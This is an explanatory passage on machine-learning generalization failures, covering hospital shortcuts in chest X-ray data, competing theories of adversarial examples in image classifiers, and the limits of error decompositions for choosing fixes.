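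Adding data from a new source can create a shortcut. When X-rays from hospitals with different pneumonia rates are combined, a network can use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia, as happened with the Mount Sinai and NIH data. This can happen even though X-rays seem to pass Ng's test, since pneumonia looks much the same everywhere. Ng considers it safe to add pictures from another source if the network is large enough and one rule fits both sources. For example, the same rule identifies cats in web and phone photographs, but no single rule predicts house prices from size in both New York and Detroit, because a house of a given size costs far more in New York.

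*When More is Less* (2023) measured how often this kind of addition does harm, across 27 combinations of a chest X-ray dataset and a disease. Every added dataset lowered worst-group accuracy in at least a third of the cases, and the NIH data did so in 59%. Balancing the data reduced that figure to 22%, but every added dataset still did harm in at least 10% of cases. Balancing is less dependable during pretraining without labels. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024) found that resampling at that stage did not consistently improve results for the worst group, and that retraining the last layer on balanced data wasn't enough either.

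More data often helps when it is also more varied or better chosen. In Sarridis and colleagues' comparison, training set size had a correlation of 0.41 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, while model size had almost none. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst group, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues go too far in attributing this gap to filtering alone, because the two averages cover different architectures, but filtered data also tended to do better when only the data differed.

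### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. For instance, an image classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed at least four explanations for this weakness, each with a different remedy, so it is a good test of whether a failure has a single diagnosis. All the experiments below took place in the laboratory.

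The usual loss doesn't measure this weakness, so theorists instead use robust risk, the probability that some change of size at most ε makes a classifier misclassify a random input. They can then define approximation, estimation and optimization error for robust risk as before.

#### Too few examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) attribute poor adversarial robustness to too little training data. They study two classes whose points form overlapping clouds. In an invented example of this setup, each input consists of 10,000 numbers. In one class, each number averages either +1 or −1, following a fixed pattern, and the other class has the opposite signs. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 obscures the pattern. The learner estimates the pattern by reversing the signs of the second class's training examples and then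 averaging all the examples. An adversary may then change every number in a new input by up to 0.5.

| Training examples | Error on unaltered inputs | Error on altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.1% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | over 40% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | under 1% |

With one example, the learner's estimate of the pattern is very noisy. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, because their noise is unrelated to the mistakes in the estimate and mostly cancels. But an adversary can shift each of the 10,000 numbers in the direction that hurts accuracy most, so the effects add up. Schmidt and colleagues prove that in this setting, where one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, every learning algorithm needs roughly ε²√d examples for robust accuracy, where d is the number of values in each input.

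The same pattern seems to hold on CIFAR-10. The researchers used adversarial training, which minimizes the loss on the worst small change to each training image. The network fit the whole training set even with these changes, but got only 47% of altered test images right, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones. Accuracy on altered images was therefore about 50 points lower in testing than in training. Ng would call this gap variance, and the remedy is more data.

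Even here, changing the model can reduce the need for data. In a second setting, where every input value is +1 or −1, linear classifiers need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 doesn't. On handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly black or white, adding a rounding step to the network greatly reduced the data it needed.

#### Too small a network

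Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, blame capacity. Their measure of fragility is the Lipschitz constant, L, the fastest rate at which a function's output can change as its input changes. Suppose a model with p weights fits n noisy examples with d values each, so closely that its training error is below the noise level. Under certain assumptions about the data, and ignoring logarithmic factors, L is then at least proportional to

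√(nd/p)

Quadrupling the number of weights halves this lower limit on L. To keep L small however much data there is, the model needs about n × d weights, whereas n weights are enough just to fit the examples. The remedy would be a much larger network.

Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust model for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion weights, while networks trained for robustness at the time had 100 million to 1 billion. They call the estimate highly speculative because it depends on guesses about the noise and about how many independent directions images really vary in. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that a number of weights proportional to n may be enough for more general data.

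This isn't quite approximation error, which concerns the best function in the class on P. That function doesn't fit the noise in the training labels, and the law applies only to models that do. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training at the noise level could avoid the need for a huge network, and they cite experiments in which early stopping helped. So a failure that seems to require more capacity may have an easier fix, which is to stop training earlier.

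#### Too much computation

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible causes of adversarial examples: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has discovered the right algorithm yet. Bubeck and colleagues doubt the first because people recognize images robustly. They also prove that if a robust classifier exists, an algorithm with unlimited time can often find one from relatively few examples, which counts against the second.

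A number of training examples that a theorist calls "relatively few" can still be an engineer's main obstacle. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and √3,072 is about 55. If Schmidt and colleagues' formula applied literally, with all constants equal to 1, a robust classifier might need about 55 times as much data, or 2.8 million images instead of 50,000.

For the third cause, Bubeck and colleagues construct a task on which a simple linear rule is accurate and a modest number of examples is enough to determine a robust rule. But any algorithm that learns only from averages over the data, as stochastic gradient descent and most other methods do, would need exponentially many queries to find the robust rule. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to all efficient algorithms under a standard assumption from cryptography.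 If image recognition were like this task, neither more data nor a larger network would help, and engineers would have to settle for a weaker kind of robustness. But the task is artificial, and neither paper proves that recognizing photographs is similarly hard.

#### Predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to the data and the training objective. They call a feature useful if it is correlated with the correct label, and robust if it stays correlated after the worst small change to the input. Ordinary training doesn't favor robust features, so a network uses any useful feature, robust or not.

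In one experiment, researchers slightly changed each training image so that a network mistook it for another class. They then labeled the image as that class, so the whole dataset looked mislabeled to a person. A new network trained on these images still did well on unaltered test images. The changes must therefore have contained patterns that predict the class of new images, not only accidents of a finite sample.

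In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier. Engineers could therefore remove fragile features from the data or change the loss so that using them no longer reduces it. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can also have other causes, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes whether the fragile features should be called useful.

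#### Which explanation is right?

The four explanations conflict less than they seem to because they concern different stages, so an engineer looking for a single cause would get a different answer before and after the first repair. Under the ordinary loss, fragile features lower the risk on P, so the problem doesn't show up in any of the three terms, as with the shortcut that beat the stable feature. Once the developer switches to robust risk, the same network has a large optimization error because nobody trained it to minimize that risk. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training dealt with this error but left a large gap between training and test accuracy, which looks like estimation error.

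Later progress came from combining several remedies. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by using a larger network and a large set of computer-generated training images. They predicted from fitted curves that, with further scaling, accuracy would level off at about 90%, close to human performance on the altered images.

Robustness is still an open research problem in 2026. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes how theorists are extending the law of robustness to other kinds of data and other loss functions. On some datasets, a network's certified robustness still depends heavily on its random seed.

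### Cheap exclusion or false assurance?

The best argument for the three terms is that engineers can use them to rule out wrong fixes with little work. Suppose a network gets 15% of its training examples wrong and the team needs an error rate of 5%. More data of the same kind almost certainly won't be enough by itself, because training error usually rises as the training set grows, and the error on new examples is usually higher still. The team already has the training error, so checking it takes no extra work, and as Ng points out, the check can save months of collecting data that won't help.

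The terms are less reliable for deciding where to work next. Accuracy on P and accuracy on Q often rise together, so improving the network on P can also reduce the data mismatch. In the example with the cat photographs, data mismatch accounts for 9 of the 11 points between human error and deployment error, so engineers might see little reason to improve the network on web photographs. But if the two accuracies follow a straight line on the probit scale with a slope of 0.7, as in the earlier example, lowering the error on new web photographs from 3% to 1% would also lower the error on phone photographs from 12% to about 7%. This would reduce the mismatch from 9 points to about 6 without any new phone photographs.

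The main argument against the terms is that small values reassure people who should still be worried. Three of the models that Sarridis and colleagues tested had ImageNet accuracies of 83.0%, 83.1% and 85.0%, but their worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars were 31.2%, 86.4% and 73.6%, respectively. A team that chose the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy would have missed the most robust one, and a team that treated the 83.0% and 83.1% models as equivalent could have picked the one that fails on most of the images in one group.

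In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with different settings. The networks had nearly the same accuracy on training and test images, but their internal features differed markedly in how well they could be used to recognize new classes of objects. Two measures of how the images of each class spread out inside the network predicted these differences much better than accuracy did.

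They then compared two released versions of each of 20 ImageNet architectures. The newer version was always more accurate on ImageNet, but when the older one scored higher on both measures, it also did better on new tasks. The measures are attractive as an extra check because they need no deployment data. But recognizing new classes is a different problem from recognizing the same classes in a new hospital, so the measures may not predict every kind of failure.

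The theory covers only average performance on P, so treating a low excess risk as permission to deploy misreads it. But Ng's recipe is meant for people who have to decide what to do next, and when all the gaps are small it gives them no reason to keep looking. The tests in the table take more work than measuring four error rates, since someone has to think of a cue to change or retrain the model several times. They are most worth the effort when the error rates look good, because a team that sees a bad error rate already knows something is wrong.

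### Testing the diagnosis itself

Whether such a diagnosis helps engineers choose a better fix is an empirical question. Researchers could test this directly by giving several teams the same failing models, telling only some of the teams how much of the error comes from approximation, estimation and optimization, and comparing the fixes they choose.

Cai and colleagues come close to this with their method for splitting the shift term into parts, each matched with remedies. They suggest reweighting or domain adaptation for a harder mix of familiar inputs, new variables or new labels for changed outcomes, and new examples for unfamiliar inputs. Their fixes worked in the census experiments, but they had arranged the shifts themselves, and one of the successful fixes was not the one matched with the largest part.

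Singh and colleagues' insurance study compared an update based on the diagnosis with retraining on all the data, but the advantage of the targeted update was uncertain. Neither study compared engineers who had the diagnosis with engineers who didn't, so they are evidence that a diagnosis can lead to a good fix, but not that engineers would have chosen a worse one without it.
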